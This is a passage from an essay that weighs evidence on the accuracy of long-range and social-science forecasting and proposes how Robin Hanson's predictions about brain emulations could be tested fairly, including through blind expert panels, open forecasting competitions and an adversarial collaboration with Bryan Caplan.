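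Kurzweil's main error, according to Luu, was to assume that accelerating growth would continue in almost every area. This criticism is relevant to Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling, which also extends a pattern of accelerating growth, but much less so to his work on cooling or signal delays, where he starts from known mechanisms.

Luu also gave Caplan a score of 100 percent, which he attributes to Caplan's habit of betting against other people's bad predictions and making very conservative ones himself. Caplan earned that record in a world where large changes are rare. In the em scenario a large change has already happened, so betting on continuity is no longer obviously safe.

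The most careful long-range evidence comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other forecasters how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). The specialists also beat a rule that used the true rate of change, which no forecaster could have known. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise didn't help.

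The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the team describes it as a way to start a conversation. They also found that the nuclear specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

These results are evidence that forecasts 25 years ahead can have some value. But the questions were about slow changes among existing countries whose recent history the forecasters knew, while Hanson has to forecast a society with no history.

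### How well social scientists forecast

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested how well social scientists could forecast trends in their own subjects. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams received a little over three years of American data on 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, support for each party, and racial bias. In May 2020, they predicted the monthly values for the next year. The organisers compared these predictions with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple rules: the past average, a random walk and a straight-line trend.

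The social scientists beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures, and beat the public on four. In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams beat all three rules on five measures. Teams did better if a member had published research on the topic, and if they used simple models. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition. In the first tournament these teams did no better than the public, while the teams that used data did better. Hanson has no data on ems, so his position is closer to that of the teams without data. The teams also tended to underestimate change in the first six months of the pandemic, apparently because they stayed close to the latest figures. Hanson assumes that things will go on as before unless the scenario gives a compelling reason for change, which could lead him into the same error.

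In one respect, the tournament set a harder task than Hanson's. The teams had to predict the exact level of measures that move for many reasons, whereas Hanson often predicts only the direction of a change with one very large cause. It's easier to predict that wages will fall if there are a thousand times as many workers than to predict how polarised Americans will be next March. The tournament is therefore better evidence about his forecasts of values and identity than about his forecasts of wages.

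Experiments offer a closer comparison, because scientists who predict an experiment's result make a conditional forecast (if we do this to people, they will do that) and the experiment then fulfils the condition. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists made such predictions. The scientists did no better than rules like "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. They also overestimated how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings replicate.

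Hanson defends the findings of social science as a whole in *Is Social Science Extremist?* and elsewhere. Bowen's result doesn't contradict him, since a field can have good findings even if its researchers are bad at predicting new ones. But Hanson predicts a new case from old findings, and if he shares the bias, his forecasts probably exaggerate the effects he takes from psychology.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* gives a more favourable result. Academics and practitioners made smaller errors than other forecasters when predicting how well interventions would work on American Republicans and Democrats. Most of this analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. The result is also compatible with Bowen's finding, because experts can predict better than laypeople and still do no better than a simple rule.

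### What a fair test would need

Organisers could test Hanson's forecasts against his chosen standard, consistency with accepted theory, without waiting for ems. They would need a list of precise questions written by someone other than Hanson or his critics. "Will ems live in large cities?" is too vague, but "Will more than half of all ems live in the ten largest cities?" would do. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* shows how to break a detailed scenario, Kokotajlo's 2021 timeline of AI, into claims that a judge can mark one at a time. One sentence of the timeline covers the size, cost and training time of the largest AI models, so a single sentence may need several marks.

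The questions should cover every part of the book, and the organisers should report separate scores for physics, economics and social life. They should also run the test twice, once assuming that employers copy today's most productive people and once assuming that they copy docile ones. The dispute over who is copied would then affect only the comparison between the two runs, whereas in Caplan's test it affected a quarter of the passages.

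In an exchange on Cato Unbound, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita cited a competition among about six quantitative forecasting methods as evidence for his own method. Hanson replied that it didn't count, because he had meant open competitions that give a wide range of forecasters a chance. Hanson's own forecasts have never been tested in one. The competitors should include economists, sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists who haven't read his book, and some members of the public. Their forecasts should also be compared with a simple rule, such as "ems will do what people do today".

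Gardner and Tetlock want a neutral arbiter who publishes all the data and sets the scoring rules in advance. For ems, a panel of experts would decide what accepted theory implies, without knowing who had made each forecast. Judges would also have to understand the claims they are scoring, and Caplan admitted that in one case he didn't. Hanson tried an "ideological Turing test", in which a person states an opponent's view as the opponent would. Caplan graded the attempt on his blog, Bet On It, marking some statements correct and others partly correct. Doing the same exercise before the scoring would reveal misunderstandings like the one about merging nations.

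A panel could judge whether Hanson applies theory well, but not whether forecasts made this way come true. To test that, the same teams should use the same method on conditional questions that will soon be answered, such as the results of planned experiments or the effects of a law that is about to change. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* is a good model. It presented forecasts from a theory of opinion change on 102 issues, along with a benchmark forecast, before the survey data came out, and stated in advance that the theory would succeed only if actual opinion was closer to its forecast than to the benchmark. If teams that reason from theory alone can't beat a simple rule on questions like these, we should trust their forecasts about ems less.

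Hanson and Caplan could settle part of their disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend. In this method, rival schools agree beforehand on bets about the issues that divide them. Both men think employers will choose the most productive ems, but they disagree about whether docile workers are the most productive at complex jobs. Researchers could measure the correlation between docility and output among living workers. Before seeing the result, each man would have to say what correlation would change his mind, which neither did in their 2016 exchange.
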